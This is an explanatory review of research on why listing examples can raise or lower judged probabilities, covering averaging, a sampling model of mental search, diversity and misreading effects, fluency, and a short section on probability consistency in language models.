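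Averaging does not explain every result. In an experiment reported in *The Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies*, people gave an average probability of 22.5% to Linda becoming a bank teller, 71.3% to her being active in the feminist movement, and 61.5% to one or the other. That last figure is well above the midpoint of about 47% and not significantly different from 71.3%. A weighted average could produce it if people gave the feminist movement about four times as much weight as the bank. But in the same experiment, people gave 42.5% to Linda taking yoga classes, 29.3% to her teaching in an elementary school, and 46.3% to one or the other. No weighted average can produce 46.3%, because it is higher than the probability of either part.

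Some answers err in the opposite direction. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) describes a study by Huang and colleagues in which 1,451 Americans judged who would win various states in the 2020 presidential election. Participants sometimes rated "A or B" as less probable than either event on its own. An average cannot be lower than all of its inputs, so averaging could explain these answers only in combination with noise or another process. Carlson and Yates, who found the same error in many of their rankings, concluded that people use several methods of judgment and that one person can switch between them within a short time.

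*The Role of Part-Set Cuing and Retrieval Induced Forgetting* reports experiments that tested whether replacement occurs in memory. They reproduced the drop that Sloman and colleagues had found with atypical examples, although the examples that participants generated suggested that some had misinterpreted the question. A further experiment adapted a procedure from memory research in which recalling some members of a category makes the others harder to recall. Recalling examples in this way influenced the effect of unpacking, as replacement would predict, but an averaging model may have fitted the probability judgments better. Both explanations could be true, since people could fail to recall some examples and average the rest.

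The effect did not appear when the set of possibilities was small. Both explanations can account for this. Someone who can keep every member of a category in mind already includes the atypical ones in the average, and naming one need not push the others out of mind.

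## Objects in an unseen photograph: a sampling model and its tests

Replacement and averaging both concern the examples a person already has in mind. In 2017, Dasgupta and colleagues proposed a third explanation, which concerns how people search for examples. In their model, a person moves mentally from one possibility to the next and stops after a limited number of steps. The search starts from the examples named in the question, and if it stops early, the possibilities it reaches still depend on that starting point.

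The model can also explain why the drop in judged probability disappears when there are only a few possibilities. Someone who can quickly consider all of them reaches the same answer from any starting point.

### How the search works

Suppose a friend is looking at a photograph, mentions that it shows a table, and asks how likely it is that the photograph also shows an object beginning with C. To work out the exact answer, a person would have to weigh every combination of objects that might appear with a table. The model requires only comparisons between two possibilities at a time:

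1. The person starts from some possibility. If the question names examples, the search starts from those, with an equal share of the steps for each. If it names none, the starting point comes to mind by chance, and common things come to mind more often.
2. Another possibility comes to mind.
3. The person compares the two. The probability of moving to the new one is min(1, w(new) / w(current)), where w is how plausible a possibility is, given what the person knows. The person therefore always moves to something more plausible, moves to something a third as plausible one time in three, and otherwise stays put.
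4. The person counts a visit to wherever the search now stands. After the last step, the answer is the share of visits that fell inside the category.

Statisticians call this method Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. With enough visits, the share approaches the correct probability from any starting point. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that people stop much sooner because thinking takes time and effort. They consider this a sensible compromise, even though it leads to errors.

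### A worked case with a chair, a canoe and a lamp

Suppose the photograph contains a table and exactly one other object, which could be a chair (weight 6), a canoe (weight 1) or a lamp (weight 3). The chance that the other object's name begins with C is then 70%. Suppose also that someone who has just thought of one of these three objects is equally likely to think of either of the other two next.

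A person who starts from the chair thinks of the lamp half the time and moves to it half of those times, since 3 / 6 is one half. After one step, the chance of being at the lamp is 25%, and the chance of still being at something beginning with C is 75%. A person who starts from the canoe moves to whatever comes to mind, because both alternatives are more plausible than a canoe. Half the time that is the lamp, so the chance of being at something beginning with C is only 50%.

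If the question names no example, suppose the person starts from the chair with probability 6/7 and from the canoe with probability 1/7. The chance of being inside the category after one step is then about 71%. The table shows the average answer after different numbers of visits, not counting the starting point.

| Starting point | 1 visit | 2 visits | 10 visits | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
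| Chair (typical example named) | 75.0% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 70.1% |
| Chair or canoe, by weight (packed question) | 71.4% | 71.1% | 70.2% | 70.0% |
| Canoe (atypical example named) | 50.0% | 60.4% | 68.0% | 69.8% |

In this example, naming the canoe always lowers the answer six times as much as naming the chair raises it. Most people who read the packed question start from the chair anyway, so naming it changes little. The rise would be larger relative to the drop if typical members were less likely to come to mind unprompted.

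Under the narrow interpretation conjecture, someone who reads about canoes neglects better examples inside the category, such as chairs. In the sampling model, that person is also more likely to think of things outside the category, such as lamps. Researchers could compare the two explanations by asking people what came to mind, but the photograph experiments recorded only probability judgments.

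### The guessing game

Dasgupta and colleagues tested the model with a game like the one above. Participants imagined that a friend had named one object, the cue, in a scene they could not see. They judged, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely the scene was to also contain an object whose name began with a particular letter.

For the cue "table" and the letter C, the typical list was "chair, computer, curtain" and the atypical list was "cannon, cow, canoe". Each unpacked question ended with a residual category, such as "or any other object starting with a C". In the first experiment, 59 people recruited online each answered nine questions, three with typical examples, three with atypical examples and three with none. They had 20 seconds per question and earned a small bonus for answering in time.

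The table gives the results of all four experiments. The t values measure the difference from the packed question relative to its uncertainty, and values above about 2 usually count as significant.

| People | What was special about the experiment | Typical examples | Atypical examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | First test, 20-second limit | Rise (t = 4.53) | Drop (t = 4.97) |
| 180 | New lists, each used with two cues | No significant change (t = 0.73 and 0.08) | Drop (t = 3.31 and 4.31) |
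| 62 | 5-second limit | Rise (t = 4.76) | Drop (t = 4.82) |
| 69 | Digits to remember | Rise (t = 4.18) | Drop (t = 7.31) |

The drop appeared in all four experiments. The rise for typical examples, which the narrow interpretation conjecture does not predict, appeared in three of them.

"Typical" has a different meaning here than in most of the earlier experiments, where a typical example was a good example of its category, as a robin is of birds. No object is an especially good example of things beginning with C. The researchers instead called an object typical if it was likely to appear in a scene with the cue, and they estimated that likelihood from a database of photographs with hand-labeled objects. Some of their classifications are surprising, such as an apple being typical in a scene with a pillow and a shoe being atypical in a scene with a kettle.

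The conjecture allows a rise when the named examples have high support and people would not otherwise have thought of them. People asked about objects beginning with C may well not think of a curtain, since they rarely sort furniture by its first letter. The rise is therefore compatible with both the conjecture and the explanation that naming examples reminds people of them.

### The same examples with a different cue

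In the second experiment, the researchers kept the lists and changed the cue. "Cabin" and "crosswalk" are likely objects in a scene with a road but unlikely in a scene with a sink, while "cup" and "coffee maker" are likely with a sink but unlikely with a road. Two other sets of lists worked the same way. Each of the 180 participants answered one question with typical examples, one with atypical examples and one with none.

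Examples lowered the judged probability, relative to the packed question, when they were unlikely in the scene. This result rules out several simple explanations of the drop. If people disliked unusual words or longer questions, for example, the same list should have had much the same effect beside a road as beside a sink. The paper gives the same test value, 3.31 with 165 degrees of freedom, for two different comparisons, so one may be a copying error. The interaction between cue and list was clear in any case (p < .001).

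Typical examples did not raise the judgment with either cue. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that the time limit in their first experiment made the rise visible, whereas Sloman and colleagues, who set no limit, found a rise only for one item, about a staple gun. But there was no rise in the cue-swap experiment, which had the same 20-second limit.

The rise may depend on which lists of examples were used. All the photograph experiments that found it used the same set. The only experiment with new lists did not find a rise, but it also named fewer examples and asked each person fewer questions, so it could have missed a small effect. The drop appeared with the new lists as well as the old ones.

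### Less time to answer, and digits to remember

If people stop searching because they run out of time and effort, then having less of either should strengthen both effects. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this prediction in two experiments that they added to the January 2017 version of their paper. The version published in October 2016 had only two experiments.

In one experiment, 62 people had 5 seconds for each question and earned more for answering faster. The rise was larger for fast responses than for slow ones (p < .05), but the drop was about the same for both (p = .4). Dasgupta later compared these results with those from the 20-second version in a doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (2019), and found similar effects overall. The fast responses alone showed a larger rise than the 20-second experiment, but not a larger drop.

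The comparison of fast and slow responses is also weaker than it looks, because people chose when to answer. They might respond quickly because a question seems easy, and easy questions may differ from hard ones in other ways.

In the other experiment, 69 people had to remember three digits while they answered. The pattern reversed, with a larger drop than in the first experiment and no significant difference in the rise. The reported t value for the difference between the two drops, 10.38, is hard to accept. Comparing the digit experiment's drop with no drop at all gives a t value of only 7.31, and comparing it with another uncertain drop should give a value below 7.31. The analysis may have treated one experiment's average as exact, which would exaggerate the confidence in the difference.

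The combined evidence gives the prediction limited support. Time pressure strengthened only the rise, and memory load only the drop. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that neither consistently strengthened both effects.

They also fitted the model to the answers by adjusting the number of visits and the number of hidden objects in the scene. The best fit was 230 visits for the first two experiments together, 170 with the 5-second limit and 110 with digits to remember. These figures fall in the predicted order, but the thesis gives wide confidence intervals. The interval for the 5-second experiment (94 to 246) includes 230, so only the digit experiment's interval (74 to 146) excludes it.

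The number of hidden objects also fell, from 6 to 3 and then to 2, although the three letter-list experiments used the same materials. The researchers interpret this as people considering fewer objects at once. But the model needed new settings for each experiment, so its good fits are less impressive than if one set of numbers had predicted all the results. The figure of 230 visits in 20 seconds is more plausible than it sounds, because most are repeated visits to the same possibilities.

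In both the paper's main text and the caption of the relevant graph, the rise comes close to zero after fewer visits than the drop, but the caption also describes the drop as fading faster. Dasgupta kept both statements in the thesis chapter based on the article. They are compatible if the drop starts out larger, because it can then lose more points than the rise and still take more visits to become too small to notice. In the canoe example, the drop shrinks from 21 points to 2 between the first visit and the tenth, while the rise shrinks from 4 points to less than half a point.

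### Weak evidence and implausible alternatives

The same process could explain two related errors, which Dasgupta and colleagues simulated with an invented set of eight diseases and their symptoms.

In the weak evidence effect, which Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported in 2011, people can judge an outcome less likely after hearing evidence for one of its weaker causes. The simulation asks whether a gastrointestinal disease caused a patient's fever, nausea and fatigue. One version adds that the patient's grandmother had stomach cancer. This should make a gastrointestinal disease slightly more likely, so the simulation raised the patient's initial chance of stomach cancer from 5% to 6%. The simulated estimate for gastrointestinal disease still fell, because stomach cancer explains those symptoms poorly and a search that started there soon moved to other diseases, including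 respiratory ones.

Fernbach and colleagues had suggested that the effect occurs because people concentrate on the weak cause and overlook better ones, which closely resembles the narrow interpretation conjecture. The effect shows that the problem can occur without a list, since a single true and relevant fact can lower a judged probability that it should raise.

In the dud alternative effect, the implausible cases are named among the alternatives to the outcome being judged. Paul Windschitl and John Chambers found in 2004 that this can make people judge the outcome more likely. In the simulation, the question asks about a respiratory disease, as opposed to "gastroenteritis, stomach cancer, or any other gastrointestinal disease". The search starts from these poor explanations and leaves them quickly, so the gastrointestinal diseases receive a smaller share of the visits and the respiratory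 diseases a larger one. Under support theory, listing the parts of an alternative should never increase the judged probability of the outcome.

This explanation requires people to judge both the outcome and its alternative from a single search, so that any probability the alternative loses goes to the outcome. That assumption fits the evidence that judgments of two complementary outcomes usually add to about 100%. The model also matches Windschitl and Chambers's finding that the effect shrank when people had more time to think.

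Another simulation addresses experiments by Derek Koehler and others, in which people gave lower probabilities to hypotheses they had come up with themselves than other people gave to the same hypotheses when they read them. In the model, someone who has to find the two most likely diseases considers many alternatives along the way. Someone given those two diseases starts from them, rejects most of what comes to mind next, and ends up more confident in them.

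These simulations show that one process can produce errors that researchers had explained separately. They are weaker evidence that people search this way, because the diseases and their probabilities were invented and the researchers chose the starting points.

### Rival models

Several rival models explain the classic unpacking effect, a rise in judged probability, by assuming that people consider only some of the possibilities. In HyGene and MINERVA-DM, people judge probabilities from what they retrieve from memory, and retrieval is incomplete or noisy. A named example fills a gap, so it can add evidence for the category but cannot remove any. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that these models can explain the rise but not the drop that occurs when atypical cases are named.

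Dasgupta and colleagues make the same objection to importance sampling, in which a person calls several possibilities to mind independently and then weights each by its plausibility. Suppose that the chair and the lamp come to mind. The answer is 6 / (6 + 3), or 67%. If the question adds the canoe, the answer is 7 / (7 + 3), or 70%. The judgment rises even though a canoe is unlikely to be near a table. Importance sampling, they argue, does not link the quality of the current possibility to the search for others. In their own model, a poor example leads people to look elsewhere.

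Either approach could still explain the drop, because the named example may replace a better one. If the canoe comes to mind instead of the chair, importance sampling gives 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. A memory model could produce a drop in the same way, and *The Role of Part-Set Cuing and Retrieval Induced Forgetting* reports some experimental support for such replacement. The drop therefore rules out only the versions of these models in which naming an example adds to what people would have considered anyway.

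Koehler's work on self-made lists provides a separate argument against importance sampling. When people could see every alternative, they no longer judged a hypothesis more probable if they had read it than if they had come up with it themselves. In the Metropolis-Hastings model, a search through a small set soon covers every alternative, so the starting point stops mattering, whereas in importance sampling the extra draw for a named hypothesis would still raise its judged probability.

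Explanations based on noise are harder to adapt. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that the noise model in *Surprisingly Rational* never allows the unpacked judgment to fall below the packed one. The Bayesian sampler, which Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed in 2020, has a similar difficulty. In this model, people draw a few samples and then move their estimate toward 50% to compensate for having so few. Two descriptions of one event should then receive the same answer on average, unless the wording changes which samples people draw. To explain the drop, the Bayesian sampler would need something like the starting points in the model of Dasgupta and colleagues.

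Anchoring has the opposite weakness, because it can explain the drop but not the rise. Someone who starts from the low probability of a canoe and adjusts upward too little will give a low answer. But starting from a chair should also give a low answer, because a chair is less probable than at least one object beginning with C. This objection would be stronger if the rise, which depended on one set of lists, were as reliable as the drop.

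In the version of the Metropolis-Hastings model fitted to the photograph answers, every possibility is equally likely to come to mind next, whereas people presumably think of lamps sooner than lichen. In the thesis, Dasgupta connects this simplification with the model's failure to reproduce errors that depend on how easily things come to mind. Dasgupta also expects the model to work only where people have a natural sense of which of two possibilities is more likely. People have seen thousands of rooms and can easily judge that a chair is more likely than a canoe, but they have no such experience of events that have never happened.

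### When the drop carries over to the next question

A biased answer to one question may influence the answer to a related question that follows. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, using the same guessing game with 84 people. They first asked, for example, how likely it was that a scene with a table also contained an object beginning with C. This question named typical examples, atypical examples or none. Participants then judged how likely it was that the scene contained an object beginning with C or R, with no examples named.

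Atypical examples again lowered the answer to the first question, and they also lowered the answer to the second (t = 5.08, p < .001). Typical examples raised the first answer but had no significant effect on the second (p > .4). Two groups could therefore give different answers to the same packed question because of a list they had seen a moment earlier.

One explanation is that people reuse an earlier judgment. Once they have judged how likely an object beginning with C is, they only need to add something for objects beginning with R. The researchers call this amortization, by analogy with spreading a cost over several uses.

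They tested the explanation in a follow-up with 80 people. On some trials the second question shared no letter with the first, so that a question about C led to one about T or R. If atypical examples merely put people in a sceptical mood, the drop should carry over to these questions too, but the researchers found no significant carry-over. Where the questions did share a letter, the answers correlated more strongly (0.41 compared with 0.15), and both the rise and the drop carried over. The evidence for the drop was weak this time. The paper reports a t value of 1.93 with p < .05, which matches a one-sided test, but the result falls just short of significance in a standard two-sided test.

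When answering a second question, people could reuse either the possibilities they thought of during the first or only the answer they reached. To test which, the researchers had participants remember digits during one of the two questions. Remembering digits during the first question should shorten the search for possibilities and make the first answer more biased. If people reuse that answer, their second answer should also be more biased. If they reuse the possibilities, they will have fewer to draw on, so the first question should affect the second answer less. The carry-over was largest when participants remembered digits during the first question, which suggests that people mainly reuse the answer.

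Participants also remembered the digits better during a second question when it shared a letter with the first, as would be expected if reusing an answer saves effort.

The carry-over is consistent with the experiment about Sarah, in which students who had only memorized the word "horses" answered the packed question normally. Participants in the guessing game had instead made a judgment about cannons, cows and canoes that was useful for the next question.

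### Tests on language models

Language models can also give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event, but recent tests suggest that their errors do not simply copy people's. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested two AI systems on 160 items, each of which had exactly one of three labels. In some items, the question was whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The systems judged statements such as "the label is not contradiction" and "the label is either entailment or neutral". These mean the same thing, but support theory predicts a higher probability for the version that lists the two labels.

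Both systems gave that version a lower probability. The average drop was 5.0 percentage points for Jev, a commercial system that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, and 6.3 points for Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with publicly available weights. The researchers turned off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning and measured its probability from how strongly it favored "yes" as the first word of its answer.

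This looks like the reversed unpacking effect but probably has a different cause. Both labels appear in every list, so the systems have no residual category to neglect, and the lists did not vary in typicality. The packed version also contains the word "not", which alone can affect a system's answer.

Averaging does not fit the results well either. If the systems averaged the probabilities of the two labels, the likelier label would often have received a clearly higher probability than the pair. Li and colleagues checked whether a label's probability was more than 5 points above that of a statement that includes it, in either wording. This happened in 8.4% of checks for Jev and 14.5% for Qwen. Carlson and Yates's students made that kind of error in most of their rankings.

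The two systems differed on other parts of the test. Jev's probabilities for the three labels, judged one at a time, added to 114% on average, as support theory would predict for people, while Qwen's added to 71%. Qwen's totals also depended on the method of asking. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation added to slightly more than 100% on average when it wrote them down, but to about 74% with the first-word method. Describing a language model as having one characteristic bias is therefore risky.

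Added detail can also affect forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of events based on stock returns. They measured inconsistency by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the models' answers. Irrelevant details in the question could increase that profit about tenfold. These details were not examples of the event, so the result concerns sensitivity to context rather than unpacking.

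In the model of human search, wording should matter less when people think longer. For language models, longer reasoning does not guarantee consistency. *Latent Coherence* (2026) reports a test of seven models on the law of total probability, which requires a direct estimate to match the one obtained by splitting the event into cases, judging each and recombining them. The two most consistent models wrote the least reasoning. Differences in how companies train their models could explain that, so the researchers also compared questions within each model. GPT-6.1 Sol reasoned slightly less on the questions it answered inconsistently, while Haiku, another of the seven, reasoned slightly more on them. Splitting a question into cases would not reliably help either, because it would correct bad direct estimates for some models and introduce errors for others.

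None of these three tests compared typical with atypical examples. The photograph questions would make this comparison simple, because swapping the cue keeps the same list and changes only how well the listed objects fit the scene.

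## A businessman's trip: similar examples, diverse examples and misread questions

All these explanations assume that people know which event they are judging. If they misread the question, the reversed effect may not be an error. Suppose someone is asked how likely an Italian businessman is to travel next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". All three cities lie in the former Eastern bloc, so the reader may think the question is about trips to Eastern Europe. Such trips are less likely than trips to Europe as a whole, so the reader would be right to give a lower answer.

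Misreading the question can lower the average answer even if only some readers do it. Suppose everyone puts the chance of a trip to any European city at 50% and the chance of a trip to an Eastern European one at 10%. If a quarter of readers answer the narrower question, the average answer is 40%. That 10-point drop is nearly as large as the 12-point drop in the experiment about Sarah and her pets, even though nobody has made an error in judging probability.

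The objection also fits the finding that atypical examples lower the judgment and typical ones do not. "A penguin, an ostrich or any other bird" may suggest that the question is about flightless birds, while "a robin, a sparrow or any other bird" does not suggest any special kind. The cue swap in the photograph experiments does not rule out the objection either. Someone who took "cabin" and "crosswalk" to mean the question was about outdoor things would give a low answer for a scene with a sink, but not for a scene with a road.

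### How people read "or other"

Courts have long read lists in this way. In 1931 the US Supreme Court ruled that a law against transporting stolen vehicles did not apply to airplanes. The law listed automobiles, trucks, wagons and motorcycles, followed by "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Under the principle lawyers call *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), a general term at the end of a list covers only things like those already named.

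In *Statutory Interpretation From the Outside*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022) tested whether ordinary readers follow the same principle. They asked Americans about a rule that mentioned "gin, bourbon, vodka, rum, and other beverages". When the rule was a law, 70% thought it covered only alcoholic drinks. When it was a company rule, 62% did, which was not significantly more than half.

Readers were more evenly divided in an experiment by Chen (2025), in *Do Linguistic Canons Matter?*, which asked roughly 1,500 US adults whether "trays, glasses, dishes, or other tableware" included paper napkins. Among people given no guidance on how to read the phrase, 48% said yes when it came from a tax bill and 54% when it came from a shop's price notice. Some of the others may not count napkins as tableware at all. Chen did not ask about "tableware" without a list, so the effect of the list is unknown.

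These studies make misreading a serious possibility, at least when the examples have something obvious in common. But the studies were about rules, and people may read a question about probability differently.

### Stating the alternative

The full question about the businessman ends "as opposed to not travelling to any European city", which makes it harder to misread. If "some other European city" meant only Eastern European cities, a trip to Paris would fit neither option. Sloman and colleagues had already used this device in their experiments on typicality.

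However, a reader has to compare the two options to notice the gap, and someone answering a dozen questions quickly may miss it. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* (2022), Hadjichristidis and colleagues therefore tested directly what people thought the categories included. They were studying a related effect, in which the judged probability depends on how similar the named examples are to one another.

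### Similar and diverse lists

The research included 1,112 people across five samples. Most of the work used 12 events, each with two unpacked descriptions. For the businessman's trip, the similar list was "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague" and the diverse list was "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki". Both ended with "or some other European city".

The researchers wanted the lists to differ only in diversity, since typicality and support can themselves change the judgment. They asked 19 students to rate how typical each example was and another 21 to rate how probable it was. They then matched Budapest with Marseilles and Prague with Helsinki, and did the same for the other events. Some pairs match poorly. As a Mother's Day present, for instance, a watch scored 4.17 out of 7 for typicality and chocolate 5.17. But across all 24 pairs these differences nearly cancel out, and the average ratings of similar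 and diverse examples differ by less than 0.05 of a point on both scales.

In Experiments 1a and 1b, people judged all 12 events on an 11-point scale from 1 (0%) to 11 (100%), so each one-point difference is 10 percentage points. In Experiment 3, each person judged only one event, either owning a car or having been ill in the last six months. The effect size, d, is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

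| Experiment | People who saw either list | Similar list | Diverse list | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 56 | 5.93 | 6.51 | 0.61 |
| 1b | 131 | 5.86 | 6.36 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 494 | 7.05 | 7.59 | 0.23 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The effect size (d) falls from one experiment to the next, but the gap stays between 5 and 6 percentage points. One person's answer to a single question varies more than an average of 12 answers, so a similar gap produces a smaller d in Experiment 3.

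Experiment 1a also had a packed group of 30 people, whose question named no examples. Their average judgment fell between the averages for the similar and diverse lists. Listing similar examples may lower the judgment, and listing diverse ones may raise it, even when the examples are equally typical and probable. But the researchers included the packed group only as a point of reference and report no test of whether its average differed from either of the others, so the experiment does not establish a reversed effect for similar examples.

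For the businessman's trip, the average judged probability was 7.5 percentage points higher with the diverse list than with the similar list in Experiment 1a, but only 2.4 points higher in Experiment 1b. The difference was in the predicted direction for 9 of the 12 events in Experiment 1a and for 10 in Experiment 1b.

### What counts as another European country?

The 102 participants in Experiment 2 judged what the descriptions covered and gave no probabilities. They read predictions that Paolo had made about Maria, such as that she "went on vacation to Austria, Germany, Switzerland or some other European country". On a separate page, they then said whether each of five statements supported the prediction. For the vacation prediction, the statements were that Maria had gone to Denmark, Scotland, Spain, the United States or Kenya. Someone who thought the prediction was about German-speaking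 countries should say that a trip to Spain did not support it.

The researchers counted an item as correct only if all five answers were right. People who saw diverse lists got an average of 10.57 of the 12 items right, compared with 9.62 for those who saw similar lists (p = .003), so some misreading does occur. It was easy to detect because the researchers chose statements that resembled the examples on the diverse lists.

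Three items showed a significant difference:

| Item | Similar list | People making an error | Diverse list | People making an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present for a mother | Necklace, earrings, watch | 21.8% | Necklace, CD, chocolate | 2.1% |
| Degree in a scientific field | Biology, pharmacology, medicine | 38.2% | Biology, psychology, mathematics | 19.1% |
| Family day out or activity | Art exhibition, museum, castle | 38.2% | Art exhibition, shopping, board games | 6.4% |

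The paper's text gives these percentages in the opposite order, which would mean that diverse lists caused more errors. It also appears to swap the sizes of the two groups. The reported test statistics fit only if 55 people saw similar lists and 47 saw diverse ones, and those group sizes give the error rates in the table.

All three categories have vague boundaries. People can reasonably disagree about whether psychology is a scientific field, but a list that includes psychology makes clear that it counts as one. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that the lists may have moved readers from one acceptable meaning to another, rather than causing them to misunderstand a clear one.

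These three items account for about three quarters of the difference in scores between the groups. For the other nine, error rates differed by less than 3 percentage points on average. A difference that small in misreading could not produce a 5-point gap in judged probability. Even if an extra 3% of people answered a narrower question and gave it a probability 50 points lower, the average would fall by only 1.5 points.

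The researchers then used the probability judgments from Experiments 1a and 1b to compare the three misread items with the other nine. The diversity effect did not differ significantly between them (p = .153). This is only weak evidence that the effect was the same, because a real difference can easily miss significance, and the item averages suggest there may be one. The gap between diverse and similar lists was about 8 percentage points for the misread items and 5 for the others in Experiment 1a, and about 7 and 4 in Experiment 1b. Misreading may have enlarged the effect for the three vague categories, but most of the effect remains without them.

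This only partly answers the objection. When people see the word "Spain", they may recognize it as a European country even if they were thinking only of the Alps a moment earlier. Hadjichristidis and colleagues would call that a failure of recall, not a misreading, but it is close to what the narrow interpretation conjecture describes. The experiment also compared similar lists with diverse ones, not atypical lists with typical ones. Its results therefore make misreading a less likely explanation of the drop for penguins or horses, but do not test that explanation. Some participants in the part-set cuing experiments, which did use atypical examples, seem to have misunderstood the question.

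### Half the tickets in a lottery

Experiment 4 used a category with a precise boundary. The researchers asked 297 people to imagine a lottery with tickets numbered from 1 to 100 and a person who had bought every ticket above 50. One group judged how likely this person was to win with "ticket number #70, #72, #74 or any other of their lottery tickets". The other group's question named tickets 57, 74 and 89 instead.

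The person holds 50 of the 100 tickets, and the named numbers make no difference to the chance of winning. But on a scale from 1 ("not at all probable") to 6 ("very probable"), the average rating was 3.68 for the similar numbers and 3.98 for the diverse ones (d = 0.26, p = .026).

It seems very unlikely that anyone took "any other of their lottery tickets" to mean only tickets in the seventies, although the experiment did not check this. The result supports the diversity effect. But the experiment had no packed version, so it doesn't show whether naming tickets 70, 72 and 74 lowered the judgment or naming 57, 74 and 89 raised it.

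The lottery also avoids a problem in the other experiments. Even when the examples on two lists are equally likely individually, the chance that at least one of them happens can differ. Asthma, bronchitis and pneumonia often affect the same people, whereas asthma, dermatitis and neurosis are more likely to affect different ones. More people may therefore have had at least one illness on the diverse list. Someone who judged only the named illnesses would then be right to give that list a higher probability. This cannot explain the lottery result, because only one ticket wins and any three tickets have the same chance.

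### Why diversity might matter

Support theory and the narrow interpretation conjecture do not predict the diversity effect, because they do not take account of how the examples relate to one another. Averaging does not predict it either, because the two lists have almost the same average support.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues took their prediction from research on how people generalize. People are more willing to conclude that all animals have an anatomical feature if they learn that tigers, chimps and mice have it than if they learn that tigers, lions and jaguars do. In 1990 Daniel Osherson and colleagues explained this by coverage, which is how similar the members of the category that come to mind are, on average, to the closest example on the list. The more diverse list covers animals better because it includes close matches for more of them. A gorilla, for example, is similar to a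 chimp but not to any of the big cats.

This is easy to calculate for the lottery, where the 50 winning numbers are on average about 11 away from the nearest of 70, 72 and 74, but only about 4 from the nearest of 57, 74 and 89.

The researchers' preferred explanation was that better coverage brings more of the category to mind. Warsaw may remind people of Budapest, Marseilles of Genoa, and Helsinki of Stockholm. They tested this in Experiment 3 by giving participants 45 seconds after the probability judgment to list as many further examples as they could. The two groups listed similar numbers of examples (5.44 for the diverse list and 5.24 for the similar one) and found it about equally easy to think of them. But those who had seen the diverse list named examples from slightly more subcategories (2.99 compared with 2.76, p = .028).

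The explanation predicts this difference, but the difference does not account for the higher probabilities. If thinking of more subcategories raises the judgment, people who listed more of them should have given higher answers, but the correlation was close to zero for both illnesses (0.04) and cars (0.02). A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, also found no significant contribution from the number of subcategories, the number of examples or the ease of thinking of them.

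The lists may be a poor record of what people had in mind when they judged the probability. People wrote them afterwards, under time pressure, and many named symptoms or car manufacturers that the researchers could not assign to a subcategory. Such noise can hide a real connection. The explanation is harder to apply to the lottery, where people did not need to search their memory to know which tickets the person held.

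Hadjichristidis and colleagues offer two alternative explanations that do not involve recalling more examples. People may judge an event more probable when the cases they imagine are close to a named example. Most winning tickets, for instance, are close to 57, 74 or 89. Or people may judge how well the list as a whole represents the category, and a mixed list of cities represents Europe better than three cities from one region. Both explanations predict higher judgments for lists with better coverage, so the four experiments cannot distinguish them.

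People may also wonder why the question names these examples. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (Hayes, Navarro and colleagues, 2019) concluded that the related effect in generalization depends on how people assume the examples were selected. Someone who reads about Warsaw, Budapest and Prague may understand that Paris counts, and still suspect that the questioner had a reason to choose three cities in the same region. Experiment 2 would not detect this suspicion, because it tested only what the category included. Researchers could remove the hint by telling participants that a computer had picked the examples at random. If the gap between similar and diverse lists then shrank, the choice of examples must have influenced the answers.

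## Familiar details and product failures: when a longer description is harder to process

In six studies, Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found that unpacking an event could often make it seem less likely, especially when the listed details came to mind easily without a list. Most of the explanations so far do not predict this, because they depend on which examples a list names. According to them, a list of robins and sparrows should not lower a judged probability, because people think of those birds anyway.

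An invented example shows why this is surprising. People could be asked for the chance that a randomly chosen Canadian was born "in the summer" or "in June, July or August". They already know that these are summer months, and none of the three is an odd example of summer. The list is hard to misread, and because it is complete, there is no residual category to neglect. Support theory predicts the same answer or a higher one for the list. The narrow interpretation conjecture predicts the same answer, and so does averaging, because the three months have about equal support. If people still gave a lower answer for the list, the cause would have to be something other than the choice of examples.

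### The cost of detail

Redden and Frederick propose that detail makes an event seem less simple. The description takes more effort to process, and people treat that effort as a sign that the event is unlikely. Psychologists call ease of processing fluency and its absence dysfluency. The researchers report evidence that the added detail reduced simplicity and that people used the resulting difficulty as a cue.

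They describe this as a mechanism that works against the other effects of unpacking, such as reminding. The effort of reading a list then lowers support, and the list can offset this only if it tells people something new. Suppose the packed description and its alternative each have a support of 40, overlooked cases would add 20, and the effort of reading any list reduces the total by a fifth.

| Cases on the list | Support before the cost | Support after the cost | Judged probability |
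|---|---|---|---|
| None (packed description) | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Familiar ones | 40 | 32 | 44% |
| Overlooked ones | 60 | 48 | 55% |

The added difficulty of processing a longer description is the same for both lists. It lowers the judged probability when the listed cases are familiar, but only makes the increase smaller when they are unfamiliar.

This could help explain why the classic effect is so unreliable. Sloman and colleagues would also have found no effect for typical examples if the salience gained by naming them roughly cancelled the fluency lost to the longer wording. But like the narrow interpretation conjecture, this account can fit any result after the fact unless researchers measure in advance how easily the cases come to mind and how much harder the list is to read.

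### When simplicity is good evidence

Being wary of complexity is often sensible, because adding a step to a chain never makes the chain more probable. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, distinguish between working out how probable competing explanations are and considering qualities such as their simplicity. Someone who relies on simplicity will often reach the right answer with less work.

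The shortcut fails for lists of alternatives. "June, July or August" has more words than "June", but it is easier to satisfy because it covers three times as many months. Readers who have learned to distrust long chains of steps may also distrust long lists. This habit would explain Redden and Frederick's result, although the result does not show where the habit comes from.

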